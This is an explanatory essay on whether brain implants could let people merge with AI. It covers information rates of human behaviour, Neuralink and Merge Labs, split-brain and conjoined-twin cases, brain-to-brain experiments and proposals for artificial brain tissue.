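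Merge Labs wants to use ultrasound, which passes through many centimetres of tissue and could cover almost the whole brain. It can distinguish details down to about a tenth of a millimetre, which is enough to map small regions, but a cube of cortex that size still holds dozens of neurons. Ultrasound alone also mostly detects changes in blood flow, which lag behind the neurons' spikes. The company therefore plans to put specially designed proteins into the neurons. When a neuron was active, its proteins would change in a way ultrasound could detect. The founders think ultrasound might also be able to alter brain activity, which would make the link work in both directions.

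The first device might sit on the dura, the membrane around the brain, and a later one might stay outside the head. Merge Labs would presumably need a gene therapy to get the proteins into the neurons. No existing gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain, and a large enough dose for one adult could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Blania expects the work to take many years.

*Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), OpenAI's explanation of its investment, promises interfaces with "much higher bandwidth" and AI that can work out what people intend from limited and noisy signals. Higher bandwidth would let a person send more information, whereas the AI would fill in what the person did not send. If the AI guesses well enough, a user could feel closely connected to it even though very little information was passing between them.

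### Ten bits per second

A wider link would help only if the brain had more to send. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, reviewed measurements from most of a century and concluded that people act, perceive and think at only about 10 bits per second. Their first example is an expert typist who produces 120 words a minute, or two words a second:

2 words × 5 characters × 1 bit = 10 bits per second.

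Typists really do depend on the predictability of English, because they slow down sharply when they have to type random letters.

The same conversion makes the implants comparable with ordinary typing and speech. Zheng and Meister give the figures for the two older implants, and Mass General Brigham reports the result for a keyboard on which each letter corresponds to an attempted finger movement.

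| Method | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Older implant, imagined handwriting | 18 | 1.5 |
| Mass General Brigham, finger movements | 22 | 1.8 |
| Neuralink, ten imagined fingers | up to 40 | 3.3 |
| Older implant, attempted speech | 62 | 5.2 |
| Neuralink, attempted speech, first week | 75 | 6.3 |
| Expert typist | 120 | 10 |
| Talking at a comfortable pace for an audience | 160 | 13 |

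Slow muscles are an obvious explanation for the limit, so Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that separate thinking from moving. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. A record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second, even though the hands had very little to do at that stage. A memory champion learned the order of a pack of cards in 12.74 seconds, a rate of about 18 bits per second.

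The rates in their survey vary more than the headline suggests. The rate is 4.9 bits per second for memorising binary digits, 28 to 45 for reading, and 30 to 50 for recognising objects at a glance. Speech has two entries, 13 for following spoken English and 39 for speaking, measured across 17 languages. The higher figure comes from research that measured information by the syllable and took less account of context, which explains part of the difference.

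A tenfold spread matters little to Zheng and Meister, because the discrepancy they want to explain is far larger. A single light-sensitive cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, so an eye's six million cones could together transmit 1.6 billion. The senses therefore deliver something like 10<sup>9</sup> bits per second to a person who uses about 10 of them, a ratio of 100 million to one. The smaller spread does matter for Musk, because someone who could express themselves at 50 bits per second instead of 10 would finish a day's writing in a fifth of the time.

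Zheng and Meister predict that even through an implant, Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, so he might as well use a telephone. They call the belief that an implant would be faster "the Musk illusion". A person could have any of roughly a thousand (2<sup>10</sup>) thoughts in the next second, and having so many options feels like having all of them at once. But only one will occur, and picking one out of a thousand conveys ten bits.

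Neuralink's cursor results fit the prediction so far. Zheng and Meister estimate that one neuron in the cortex conveys about 10 bits per second, so a thousand electrodes, each recording a different neuron, could in principle collect about 10,000 bits per second. P15's record is about a thousandth of that. But the task may limit users as much as their brains do, because they have to find each target before they can choose it. A better test would use ten times as many working electrodes and many kinds of task. If nobody got far past 50 bits per second, the device would be an unlikely cause of the limit.

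Musk's figure for human output, less than one bit per second, is an average over the whole day, so it understates how fast people can communicate. Most people average so little because they spend most of the day not typing or talking, and a faster link would not give them more to say. Someone who typed at 10 bits per second for two hours and 24 minutes a day would average one bit per second.

### Is there a faster stream underneath?

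Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objects that the survey leaves out unconscious processes such as walking. He called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", but said unconscious processes could run at much higher rates (Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study estimating the human brain's information* (2025)). He and Andrew Pruszynski published a similar criticism in 2025.

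Matt Angle, who heads the BCI company Paradromics, gives a calculation that shows how large the difference could be. In Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he takes 14 major groups of joints, allows each only ten positions and records them ten times a second. Describing a person's posture then takes

14 × log<sub>2</sub>10 × 10 ≈ 465 bits per second.

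That overstates how much the brain has to decide, because joints tend to move together and posture hardly changes in a tenth of a second. Even so, catching one's balance on ice probably takes more information than typing.

Meister told Neith, in *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, that fast unconscious processing is possible in principle but that he has seen no evidence of it. He would like to find someone who learned or did something much faster than expected without being aware of it. Sauerbrei seems right that the 10-bit figure does not cover everything the nervous system does. It is less clear that this helps Musk, because the balance corrections that would be useful to a robotic leg would not help an AI working on a proof.

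Angle defends high data rates on other grounds. A police camera needs a sharp picture to read a number plate, although the plate number takes only a few bytes to send to the billing office. Similarly, an implant may have to record many neurons in detail to recover a decision that can be expressed in a few bits. He also argues that people care about more than their decisions. He imagines a fairground game in which the player throws a basketball into the left hoop when a screen shows a cat and the right hoop when it shows a dog. The decision contains only one bit, but nobody would pay to sit in a chair and say "left" instead. Few people would permanently swap their sight for a voice describing the room, or let an AI move their body for them.

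Angle has a commercial interest in high data rates, but these are good reasons to build better implants for people who have lost their sight or movement. They don't support Musk's argument. Angle accepts for the sake of argument that behaviour runs at less than 100 bits per second, and says that at that rate a 1959 telephone modem could transmit everything a person wanted to do. An implant that restored the feel of a golf swing would be worth having, but it wouldn't make its owner think faster.

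A deeper objection is that behaviour may be a poor measure of the speed of thought. Zheng and Meister use the game of Twenty Questions to estimate that speed. If 20 yes-or-no questions are usually enough to identify what someone thought of, the thinker picked one of about a million things in a few seconds, which is again 10 bits per second or less. But this counts only the result of the thinking. By the same measure, a chess program that picks one of 32 legal moves in a second conveys only five bits per second, though it may have examined millions of positions to choose that move.

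Zheng and Meister reply that people, unlike chess programs, think about one thing at a time. Even grandmasters consider moves one after another. However, some process has already narrowed 32 legal moves to the three or so that a grandmaster considers, and the grandmaster usually can't report how. Colin Camerer, an economist at Caltech, suggested to Neith that it may be hard to show everything the inner brain can do through experiments, and he wants researchers to study experts at much more complicated tasks.

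*More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (Jiang, 2026) leaves open whether a faster inner stream exists, but gives an evolutionary reason to doubt that it is faster by orders of magnitude. Mammals' brains grew several thousandfold in volume while their main rhythms kept similar frequencies. One suggested explanation is that the brain had to keep time with the muscles, which contract at much the same speed in a mouse and a human. A brain that evolved to run a body would have had little use for plans that changed a thousand times faster than the body could act. This is a decent argument against a very fast stream but a weaker one against a wide stream, since each state could still contain a lot even if steady rhythms limit how often it changes.

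### What a person can confirm

Jiang's main contribution is to separate three things that people call bandwidth. The first is the capacity of the device, such as the number of electrodes and how finely they record. The second is the number of different brain states that software can distinguish in the recordings. The third is the rate at which the person can recognise some of those states as what they intend and release them as their own expression. Adding electrodes directly increases the device's capacity and often helps software distinguish more states, but the third depends on how fast the person can form an intention and approve it.

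The last two differ because a brain contains much that its owner does not mean. A word can be active because the person is about to say it, has just read it, or has considered it and decided to keep quiet. A person may prepare to reach for something and then decide not to. A classifier might detect a preference that the person has not admitted to themselves. Jiang compares an implant that picks up all this to a side-channel probe, a tool that reveals what a computer is doing through by-products such as its power use rather than its official output.

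The problem already arises in one of Neuralink's October prototypes, which detects when the participant is trying to speak so that he no longer has to press a button before and after. If the detector is not sensitive enough, he will have to repeat himself, and if it is too sensitive, the prototype may say aloud something he only thought.

AI predictions can help an implant user reply faster, but only up to a point. t3n's *Neuralink-Patient enthüllt* describes Bradford Smith, the first person with ALS to get a Neuralink implant, who used Grok to suggest and draft some of his replies on X. Suppose an AI offers three drafts of 50 words each. Choosing one conveys log<sub>2</sub>3, or about 1.6 bits, while the reply contains about 250. The user has to read all three drafts to choose responsibly. At Zheng and Meister's reading rates, this takes 17 to 27 seconds, which is roughly three or four times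 as fast as the 75 seconds needed to write one reply at 40 words a minute. To go much faster, the user would have to stop reading the drafts, and then it would be hard to say that the words were his. The neurologist Eran Klein, who studies the ethics of brain implants, described the choice to t3n as a trade-off between speed and accuracy.

Jiang writes about communication, where confirmation matters because other people will hold the speaker to what was said. Two parts of one mind may not need it. A person does not approve each signal that passes between the halves of their brain, or each memory before using it. So an advocate of merging could accept all of Jiang's analysis and still argue that a true merger would skip the third stage. The AI would draw on the person's half-formed ideas, discarded options and unspoken doubts while the person was still thinking, and the person would receive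 the AI's half-formed ideas in return.

This answer is coherent, but it undermines the reason Musk gave for merging. A person who confirms each message keeps a veto, but this limits the link to perhaps 10 to 50 bits per second. Without confirmation, the link might carry far more and would come closest to making human and AI one, but it would also leave the person with the least control. The AI would be acting on thoughts that the person might have rejected, and it could influence the person before they had made up their mind.

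### Writing into the brain

To send ideas back to the brain, the link must also write to it, and writing is much less developed than reading. An implant can do this by passing a small current through an electrode to make nearby neurons fire. Surgeons have given blind people implants that stimulate the retina's output cells with signals from a camera. According to Zheng and Meister, after decades of work every recipient was still legally blind, and the main companies had gone out of business. Neuralink wants to stimulate the visual cortex instead. Its *Clinical Trials* lists a human trial of this as upcoming and reports an implant in a blind cat named Kaya. LatestLY reports that Musk expects the first version to give low-resolution vision.

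Other kinds of stimulation already work. Jiang cites experiments in which artificial touch sensations helped people control a robotic arm, and implants that detect abnormal brain activity in epilepsy or Parkinson's disease and respond with a pulse. In these cases the signal is simple or of a kind the brain already handles. Artificial touch, for example, arrives where touch signals normally do, so the patient knows how to use it.

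A skill is harder to deliver through an implant. Jiang gives the example of copying a pattern of activity from one pianist's cortex to another person's. The pattern would have to suit the second person's hands, muscles, hearing and habits of correcting mistakes, which all differ from the first pianist's. Riding a bicycle also depends on a loop between the brain, the body and the bicycle, which people tune by wobbling and correcting. Stimulation might shorten the practice by giving better feedback or making the brain more ready to change, but Jiang doubts that it could replace practice altogether.

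Jiang deliberately excludes facts and abstract ideas from this argument, though they are mostly what someone merging with an AI would want. Knowing the boiling point of mercury, for example, does not depend on the shape of a person's hands. The brain also has plenty of room for such knowledge. Zheng and Meister estimate its storage capacity at up to about 50 terabytes, counting five bits for each of 10<sup>14</sup> synapses. They calculate that someone who learned at a memory champion's rate day and night for 100 years would take in less than 4 gigabytes.

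The difficulty in writing knowledge into a brain is getting it to the right place. A book of 100,000 words contains about 500,000 bits at one bit per character, and a fast reader finishes it in about three hours. To write it into a brain in one minute, an implant would have to deliver over 8,000 bits per second, which is not an extraordinary rate for electronics. But electrodes make neurons fire, while lasting memories are generally thought to lie in the strengths of the connections between neurons. The implant would have to change the right connections out of 100 trillion, and each brain stores what it knows in its own way. This is a concrete form of Yudkowsky and Soares's worry that nobody has decoded the brain's data format.

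A person could avoid the problem by leaving the book in the computer and asking for the relevant sentence when they needed it, as Otto does with his notebook. Ten to fifty bits per second is enough for looking things up but not for understanding them, because someone who can look up every line of a proof may still not see why it works. Seeing why might require holding most of the proof in mind at once.

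### Device, brain or measure

Speech through an implant is still limited by the device. The best result from Neuralink's implant is about half the ordinary pace at which people with ALS could talk before they became ill. There is no sign that their brains can no longer support that pace, so better electrodes and decoders should close most of the gap. Writing information into the brain is limited both by the device and by ignorance of how the brain stores knowledge.

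Neuralink's best users match or beat mouse users at controlling a cursor, and further gains will probably depend on the task and on how quickly a person can find and choose a target. For cursor control, Zheng and Meister's claim that the brain limits the speed looks right to within a factor of five. An implant will not let a person give an AI instructions thousands of times faster than speaking would.

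The figure of 10 bits per second measures choices that an observer can tell apart. It leaves out the activity that produced them, so it does not show that brain and machine could never form one mind. A single cone cell conveys more than 20 times as much, and it is part of a mind. The figure does rule out the simplest version of Musk's plan, in which the brain already produces finished thoughts much faster than the fingers can express them. A link that made human and AI one would have to work on thoughts before they were finished. No implant does this yet, and adding electrodes would not be enough, because nobody has shown what such a link should read, where it should write, or how the person would notice if it went wrong.

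## Joined and divided brains: what it takes to share a mind

Nearly every brain already has a link that carries unfinished thoughts between its left and right hemispheres. This link, the corpus callosum, is a thick band of nerve fibres. Each fibre is an axon, the long branch that carries a neuron's spikes, and runs from a cell in one hemisphere to the other. The neuroscientist Christof Koch, in *What Split-Brain Patients Reveal About Consciousness*, likens the callosum to a ribbon cable with about 200 million axons.

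A rough upper estimate of its capacity assumes that each fibre carries five spikes a second and that each spike conveys 2 bits:

2 × 10<sup>8</sup> fibres × 5 spikes per second × 2 bits = 2 × 10<sup>9</sup> bits per second.

The true figure is probably much lower, because neurons often fire together, and a spike that repeats a neighbour's signal adds little information. The fibre count is also uncertain, and a higher count would raise the estimate. Fabri and Polonara (2023) give a range of 200 to 800 million fibres.

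That is about 200,000 times the 10,000 bits per second that Neuralink's thousand or so electrodes could collect at best. The callosum also carries signals in both directions, while the implant only reads them. The disputed figure of 10 bits per second for human behaviour is compatible with this because it excludes the brain's internal traffic.

### Cutting the callosum

Surgeons sometimes cut the callosum to stop severe epileptic seizures from spreading across the brain. The patients recover and seem much the same. According to Koch, their IQ is unchanged, they have their usual sense of self, and they don't report that their visual field has shrunk.

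In the 1960s Roger Sperry and his student Michael Gazzaniga, at Caltech, found that a great deal had changed in split-brain patients. Their experiments relied on the brain's crossed wiring. The left hemisphere controls the right hand, receives the right half of the visual field and, in most people, produces speech. *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025) gives the example of a patient who closes their eyes and holds a comb. The patient can name the comb when it is in their right hand. When it is in their left hand, they can't name it but will run it through their hair if told to use it.

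In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) describe a test that comes closer to shared thinking. The experimenter shows the word "hot" on the left and "dog" on the right. The patient reports seeing only "dog", while the left hand draws a fire. Each hemisphere has understood its own word, but the patient never combines the two into "hot dog".

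Koch concludes that these patients have "two conscious minds in one skull". He describes a neurologist asking one woman how many seizures she had had since her operation. Her right hand held up two fingers, and her left hand reached over and forced them down. After more attempts, she raised three fingers on one hand and one on the other, and said that her left hand often did things on its own.

The philosophy blog iCog discusses a difficulty that the philosopher Thomas Nagel raised for this view in 1971. Outside the laboratory, a split-brain patient behaves like one person. Nagel asked whether we can deny that the patient is one person just because the two halves of the brain work together in an unusual way. If we can, he worried, it might be hard to avoid concluding that everybody has two minds.

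In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues challenged the experimental evidence as well, reporting on patients with a completely cut callosum who could respond with either hand to things shown on either side. Pinto, Villa and colleagues (2023), in *Visual integration across fixation*, hold that automatic processes are split in such patients but conscious ones remain unified. Some signals do cross between the hemispheres, presumably through deeper connections that surgeons leave intact. *Interhemispheric Integration after Callosotomy* pools 50 years of data on how quickly patients react when a stimulus and the responding hand are on opposite sides. Crossing added about 36 to 61 milliseconds to their reaction times, more than it adds in healthy people.

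Bekir and colleagues tested three new patients with a completely cut callosum and found the classic pattern. One of them, TJ, located a touch correctly 26 times out of 26 when she answered with the same hand, but only 4 times out of 30 when she answered with the other. The researchers suspect that Pinto's patients relied on cross-cuing, in which one hemisphere picks up hints from what the other makes the body do. More tests could settle whether that is right, but they would not answer Nagel's question of how to count minds once all the behaviour is known.

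TJ's case also suggests that a person can feel whole and explain themselves confidently without access to half of their brain. If so, feeling at one with an AI would be poor evidence of having merged with it. When TJ held an object in her left hand, she said she felt nothing there, although she could point accurately to where that hand was touched. When her right hand could not copy a simple pattern with coloured blocks, she blamed her eyesight, but her left hand then copied most of the patterns quickly.

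### The patient who kept a centimetre

The most surprising recent case is a man known as BT. His surgeon meant to cut the whole callosum but stopped early because of trouble with an artery, leaving about a centimetre intact at the back, in the splenium. The textbook view is that each part of the callosum handles a different kind of information and that the splenium handles vision, so Bekir and colleagues expected BT to combine what he saw on the two sides but not what he felt.

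BT's behaviour showed no disconnection. He located touches with the opposite hand ten times out of ten and named four of the five objects placed in his left hand. Using brain scans, Santander, Bekir and colleagues found in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* that activity in his two hemispheres was still widely coordinated, whereas a complete cut had badly disrupted this coordination in other patients.

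A whole callosum is about ten centimetres long. If the fibres were spread evenly along it, BT would have kept about a tenth of them, or 20 million, with a capacity of up to 2 × 10<sup>8</sup> bits per second. BT would still have had about 20,000 fibres for every electrode on Neuralink's implant.

BT was tested six years after his operation. Other patients with only the splenium left were tested within six months of surgery and had some of the usual deficits. BT's brain probably rerouted signals through the remaining fibres, so that regions with no direct connection could still work together. Bekir and colleagues also suggest a threshold for how much of the splenium must remain, since another patient with persistent deficits may have kept a smaller piece than BT did. The evidence comes from one man and a handful of bedside tests, and "unity" here means only that he passed them. It is still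 the best available evidence that a link can lose most of its fibres and keep two halves of a brain joined.

Koch expects a more dramatic threshold. In a conversation with the neurosurgeon Michael Egnor, published by Mind Matters (2025), he imagined adding fibres between their two brains. They would remain two people for a while, but then, abruptly, "Mike will disappear. Christof will disappear", and a single mind with four hemispheres and two mouths would replace them.

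The prediction comes from integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with phi, roughly a measure of how much a system does as a whole beyond what its parts do separately. Koch explains elsewhere that the switch would come when the phi of the two connected brains exceeded the phi of either one. The theory is controversial. BT's case does not confirm it, because a threshold for passing tests of coordination need not be a threshold for having one consciousness.

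Egnor objected that nature had already tried the experiment.

### Krista and Tatiana Hogan

He meant Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born in October 2006 and joined at the head. A thin band of tissue, which their neurosurgeon calls a thalamic bridge, appears to connect one girl's thalamus to the other's. The thalamus relays most sensory signals to the rest of the brain.

For *Could Conjoined Twins Share a Mind?* (2011), Dominus spent five days with the family when the girls were four. Krista gulped a drink through a straw, and Tatiana, who was not looking at her, put a hand below her own breastbone and said "Whoa!" When Dominus tickled Tatiana's foot where Krista could not see it, Krista said, "Now do me."

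In *A Case of Shared Consciousness* (2020), the philosopher Tom Cochrane collects later reports, mostly from television documentaries. With her own eyes covered, Tatiana can describe what Krista sees through both eyes, and Krista can describe what Tatiana sees through one. Each feels touches on the other's body, and each can apparently move one of her sister's limbs as well as her own. They cry together when one is hurt. They also say that they talk to each other in their heads, though their mother told Maclean's that this became less reliable after a seizure.

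Some of the evidence is physiological. When the twins were two, their surgeon covered Krista's eyes, attached electrodes to her scalp and flashed a strobe light at Tatiana. The electrodes picked up a strong response at the back of Krista's head, where the brain processes vision. The test also worked with the twins' roles reversed. The surgeon never published the results. Cochrane also cites a documentary's report of brain imaging, in which Tatiana's brain processed signals from Krista's right arm and Krista's brain processed signals from Tatiana's left leg. When Cochrane wrote, no thorough scientific study of the twins had appeared, partly because their family did not want researchers to experiment on them.

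Most of the other evidence is anecdotal, and the anecdotes sometimes conflict. In Dominus and in Maclean's, Krista likes ketchup and Tatiana is disgusted to taste it, but in Cochrane's paper the roles are reversed. The silent conversations would be easy to check. Cochrane suggests asking the twins to agree in their heads on a number from one to a thousand and then say it aloud together. A few matches in a row would be hard to explain any other way. For now, it is very likely that sensations cross the bridge, but much less certain that thoughts do.

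Assuming the reports are accurate, Cochrane considers three ways to understand them. The twins might share one consciousness, have two that overlap, or have two separate ones, with the bridge passing copies from one to the other. He thinks the first is unlikely because the girls have different tastes and personalities, they fight, one can sleep while the other is awake, and each believes she can do things her sister cannot.

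He illustrates the overlap with musical chords. Two people might share a single experience of the note D, while one also hears an F sharp, making a major chord, and the other an F natural, making a minor one. The shared experience would then be part of two different larger ones. In the same way, one pain in Krista's arm might belong to both twins, even if it frightened only one of them.

No practical test can distinguish sharing from copying. In either case, the girls would give matching reports but could still react differently. In principle, a scientist could alter one twin's experience of the pain and see whether the other's changed too, but nobody has instruments that precise.

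Cochrane therefore relies on a general argument. The brain has no central place where everything becomes conscious, so he thinks each piece of an experience is located where the brain processes it. Much of the processing of a pain in Krista's arm happens in her thalamus or earlier, before anything reaches Tatiana. If part of the pain is located where that processing happens, both girls have that same part.

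It is unclear whether anything at that early stage is conscious, which weakens the argument. Some theories hold that a sensation becomes conscious only through later processing, which the twins do not share. Cochrane replies that the later processing might make the earlier stage conscious without copying it elsewhere. That is possible, but it is a general claim about consciousness that evidence from the twins cannot confirm.

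On any of these readings except the first, the twins are evidence against the idea that a direct link between brains turns two people into one. They have had such a link since before birth, and they still have to compromise about where to go. Their mother thinks they have a private system for deciding whose turn it is. Koch could reply that the bridge is too thin to reach his threshold, but then his theory allows two people to share a great deal without merging.

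### Sending bits from one brain to another

Artificial links between people have been much more modest. *Conscious Brain-to-Brain Communication in Humans Using Non-Invasive Technologies* (Grau, Ginhoux and colleagues, 2014) describes sending a greeting from India to France. The sender imagined moving their hands for a 1 and their feet for a 0, and scalp electrodes detected the difference. The bits went by email to Strasbourg, where a robot held a magnetic coil against the receiver's head. The coil's pulses made the receiver see a flash of light for a 1 and nothing for a 0.

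The researchers encoded the first message, "hola", in 20 bits and sent it seven times so that a majority vote among the copies could correct errors. Across the whole link, 11% of the bits arrived wrong in the first experiment and 4% in a second one with the word "ciao". If errors are random, a vote among seven copies reduces an 11% error rate to about 0.4%. Both words arrived intact. At two bits a minute, the 140 bits for each word took 70 minutes to send.

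Other early work did not use a code. In *A Direct Brain-to-Brain Interface in Humans* (2014), Rao, Stocco and colleagues had one person imagine a movement in a computer game and used the resulting brain signal to trigger stimulation of a second person's motor cortex, which made that person carry out the movement.

*BrainNet* (Jiang, Stocco and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known attempt to link the brains of more than two people. Five groups of three played a game like Tetris, in which they had to decide whether to rotate a falling block. Two senders in each group could see the gap the block had to fill, but the receiver could not. Each sender chose by looking at one of two flickering lights, which produced different rhythms in the brain. The receiver then got a magnetic pulse that produced a flash of light for "rotate" and none for "don't". The receiver decided, the senders saw the result,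 and everyone had a chance to correct it.

The groups were right in 81% of trials on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The software corrupted one sender's advice in 10 of the 16 trials, and the receivers gradually learned to trust the other sender. Even so, the link carried very little information. Each signal could convey at most one bit, and the receiver's choices reflected only about a third of a bit from the reliable sender and a twentieth of a bit from the unreliable one. For safety, the pulses had to be eight seconds apart.

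### Why a message is not a shared thought

These links are much slower than the callosum, which on the estimate above could carry 60 billion times as much as the link from India to France, but a faster link of the same kind would still only send messages. The receiver in Strasbourg saw flashes and reported them, and the researchers decoded the reports into letters. The link never made anyone think "hello". In BrainNet, a flash meant "rotate" because the experimenters had said so, and the same instruction could have been given by telephone. The flash conveyed nothing about the shape of the gap or the sender's reasons.

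A video call carries millions of bits per second without merging the people on it. Each person finishes a thought, puts it into a form the other can recognise, and waits for the other to interpret it. In a brain with an intact callosum, "hot" and "dog" are combined before the person has settled on anything to report, and neither hemisphere has to decode the other's conclusions. If Bekir and colleagues are right about cross-cuing, the hemispheres resort to it when they can only send messages.

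Bypassing the receiver's judgement is not enough to share a mind either. In Rao's experiment, one person's intention moved another person's body. This gave the first person some control over the second, but the second did not come to share the intention.

### Whether minds can combine

Danaher and Petersen's *In Defence of the Hivemind Society* distinguishes two kinds of unity that a combined mind might have. A group has rational unity if it acts as a single agent, with common beliefs, goals and plans. It has phenomenological unity if its members in some sense have the same experiences. Both come in degrees. A well-run company has some rational unity but no phenomenological unity, while the Hogan twins may have a good deal of phenomenological unity and still disagree about what to do next.

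The philosophers Danaher and Petersen think people already form loose hiveminds, as couples and teams, and that technology could take this much further. At the extreme, the members would dissolve into the collective and could not be recovered. They argue that even this might be a good future, because it could serve things people already value, such as intimacy, impartiality and meaning.

Their case that it is possible is stronger for rational unity than for shared experience. For shared experience, they cite the rubber hand illusion, in which a person feels touches on a fake hand. The illusion shows how easily a brain can misplace a sensation, but the experiment involves only one mind. They also cite the philosopher Paul Churchland, who described the callosum as a channel between two systems that have to learn to communicate. He thought that if the hemispheres can learn this, the hemispheres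 of different people could too. In *Coalescing Minds*, Sotala and Valpola (2012) propose artificial connections that might do anything from improving communication to merging minds completely. One version is an exocortex, an artificial extension that several brains would share.

Luke Roelofs, who wrote a book on combined minds, thinks one mind can form without another disappearing. In *Composite Subjectivity and Functional Structure*, on The Brains Blog, Roelofs compares a person with the solar system. A person is conscious because their brain is. The solar system contains the same brain but is not conscious, because the brain has practically no effect on it, whereas the brain controls what the person does and responds to what happens to them. So a whole shares the experiences of a part to the extent that the part is sensitive to the rest, controls it and coordinates with it.

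If two brains ran one body, Roelofs would count three subjects: the two brains and the whole. But the whole's experiences might not be unified, since two well-trained people could steer one robot without sharing any more experience than people ordinarily do. Roelofs suspects that unity depends on some kind of integration of information, but admits having no worked-out theory of it. There is no agreed theory either, so engineers can't currently specify what a link would have to do to merge two streams of experience into one.

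### From two brains to a brain and an AI

The slow biological fibres of the callosum join two hemispheres into one mind, and BT needed only a fraction of them. This refutes the strictest form of the interface premise, that no physical link could ever carry enough information to join two systems in this way. Kurzweil's target of up to tens of millions of connections is about the number of fibres that BT kept.

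But besides being connected, BT's hemispheres consisted of the same kinds of cells and had worked together through a full callosum for 22 years before the operation. The twins' brains have been adapting to the bridge between them since before birth. Some people born without a normal callosum can still pass information about touch between their hemispheres, because unusual tracts grew elsewhere as their brains developed. An adult who connects to an AI has no such history with it. The AI may have internal states that correspond to "dog", but they are patterns of numbers that no neuron has learned to respond to.

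The AI could do much of the learning instead. But an implant's software learns to read attempted movements by having the user follow set targets, which show what the user is trying to do, and nobody can supply the correct reading of a half-formed thought. The brain and the AI would probably have to learn as hemispheres do, by keeping whatever helps them act well together, and that could take a long time. Michael Miller, who works on the split-brain studies, told Fernandez he suspects that BT's brain did most of its reorganising in the first year.

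This is a problem for one of the better replies to the pace premise, that a person joined to the latest AI would improve along with it. Developers replace their best models every few months. Someone who needed a year to grow together with one model would always be joined to an old one, or would keep starting again. A stable layer between the brain and the AI, something like an exocortex, could spare the brain from relearning each time. But the person would then have merged with the layer, and would only be exchanging messages with the newest AI.

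Another option is to build a more suitable partner for the brain. Practical Ethics describes a proposal by the neuroscientist Masataka Watanabe to connect a living hemisphere to an artificial one through an artificial callosum. A brain would find it much easier to work with a machine that closely imitated a hemisphere than with a language model. But that machine would be only about as capable as a hemisphere, and people who want to keep up with AI are hoping for more.

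It is also unclear whether an AI would have any experiences to share. Koch, who is willing to imagine fusing brains, is deeply sceptical about uploading minds to computers, according to Nautilus. If AI is not conscious, a person could still have rational unity with it. That is enough for a merger, since the person's mind only has to be a working part of the system.

The natural cases are least helpful for understanding a merger in which one side is vastly more capable, because the two hemispheres are about equal, and so are the twins. Roelofs's comparison suggests looking at whether the AI is sensitive to the person's thoughts and whether they affect what it does. If so, the person is related to the whole somewhat as a brain is related to its owner. If the thoughts make no difference to the AI, the person is inside the larger system only as a brain is inside the solar system, however many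 fibres connect the person and the AI.

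## Artificial brain tissue, gradual replacement and brain emulation

Watanabe's artificial hemisphere would join a healthy one. *From a surgeon's stroke to a third hemisphere* (Serruya, 2026) proposes something similar for a man who has lost part of his brain. The patient, Dr. G., was an orthopaedic surgeon until he had a stroke. Therapy and nerve stimulation gave him back enough use of his arm to wash himself, but his speech is still slow and ungrammatical, and the stroke also impaired his reading and writing. A speech implant like Casey Harrell's would probably not help, because it needs healthy tissue that produces speech signals, and the stroke destroyed much of that tissue.

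The neurologist Serruya proposes a device called the Auxilium. It would record from the patient's remaining brain tissue, send the signals to a module outside the skull, and stimulate the brain with the module's response. The module might be software, chips that imitate neurons, or living neurons in an incubator. In the most ambitious version, surgeons would build a "third hemisphere" in the patient's abdomen, which has a good blood supply and more room than the skull. A cable of living nerve fibres would connect it to the brain.

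### Ports and processors

Serruya doubts that adding channels to a brain implant will lead to a merger with AI, and compares the extra channels to USB ports, which let a computer connect to more devices but do not speed up its processor. Most neurons fire no more than about 200 times a second because the ion channels in their membranes take time to open and close, and recording with more electrodes does not change this. Linking a brain to a much faster machine therefore does not make the brain as fast as the machine.

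Serruya's blog post *Bandwidth Is Not the Bottleneck* argues that giving a brain more channels for information would not make it more intelligent. A bonobo's eyes, ears and hands handle about as much information as a person's, so Serruya reasons that the difference in intelligence must come from how the brain processes that information, and that even a perfect Neuralink would not give a bonobo human intelligence. People have more loops connecting the cortex to deeper structures, and larger areas that combine information from different senses.

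The USB analogy is a weaker objection to merging than it seems. Plugging an external graphics processor into a laptop can let someone play games the laptop could not run before, even though its own processor is no faster. The Auxilium, which also needs ports, depends on the same idea. Serruya gives good reasons to think ports are not enough, but how much a person could gain depends on what the ports connect the brain to and whether the brain can use it.

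### Lost connections and lost computation

A stroke can cut the link between two working brain areas, or it can destroy an area itself. Serruya wants to find out which kind of loss a device has to make up for by trying modules of increasing complexity. The simplest copies activity from one part of the brain to another, and a slightly more complex one changes the signal by a fixed rule. Serruya counts both as replacement connections because neither has memory. A module counts as replacement computation once it has an internal state, so that its output depends on what happened earlier as well as on the present signal. More elaborate modules also learn, or stay active without input.

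The patient was missing a connection if a relay restores the lost ability, and computation if only a module with its own internal activity helps. Serruya expects patients to fall along a continuum between these cases, depending on how much tissue they lost and how quickly.

The first participants would be people with epilepsy who already have electrodes in their brains to help doctors find where their seizures start. In one proposed experiment, they play Ms. Pac-Man while the electrodes give them directions, perhaps as flashes of light. The directions come from a simple program in one condition and from living neurons in another, with the same delay and information rate in both. The researchers also replay a module's output from an earlier session, which stimulates the brain in a similar way but does not respond to what the player is doing. If a module does no better than its own recording,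 it is not contributing anything.

Serruya predicts that living tissue will produce the best Ms. Pac-Man scores, especially when hundreds or thousands of pieces work together. That seems doubtful, because an ordinary program can play the game very well and could flash the right direction to the player. A high score would then show that the player had received good advice, which they could also have heard through an earphone.

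Serruya admits that no known property cleanly separates a tool from a part of the brain, and suggests some indirect tests. After practising with the module, a person might do better at a related task without it. Using the module might interfere with another task, as if both needed the same mental resources. Its activity might also stay correlated with the brain's while the person rests. These results would be better evidence of a merger than a game score.

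Nobody has run these experiments. Serruya presents the Auxilium as a hypothesis. Success in people with epilepsy would not prove that it could restore Dr. G.'s language, because those patients still have most of the circuits he lost. The brain might also need a long time to learn to use the module, as people with cochlear implants have to learn to hear.

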